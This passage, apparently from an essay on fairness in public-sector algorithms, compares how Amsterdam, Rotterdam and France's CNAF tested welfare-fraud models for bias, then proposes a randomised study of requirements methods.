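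Lighthouse Reports also investigated Rotterdam and the French social security agency CNAF, which are loosely comparable to Amsterdam. Rotterdam told the journalists it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and CNAF had never audited its model for bias. Rotterdam eventually suspended its model after the journalists found bias against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. Amsterdam had chosen a fairness criterion in advance and measured its model against it, so the city could discover the problem itself and stop within months.

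This suggests that an explicit criterion helps an organisation notice unfairness, even when the criterion is incomplete. But the cities also differed in other ways. Amsterdam had seen earlier scandals, and its officials may have been more willing to stop, regardless of what they had written down. A city that cared less about fairness could choose a criterion and ignore the result.

A fairer comparison would give several teams the same project and randomly assign half of them to use requirements methods. The researchers would also have to define a better result. If they counted only measurable requirements, a team that quickly adopted one metric could score higher than a team that discovered the claimants' objection to the whole project. They could ask benefit recipients to judge the specifications without knowing how each team had worked. Later, they could test the finished systems on new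 applicants, using criteria the teams had not chosen.
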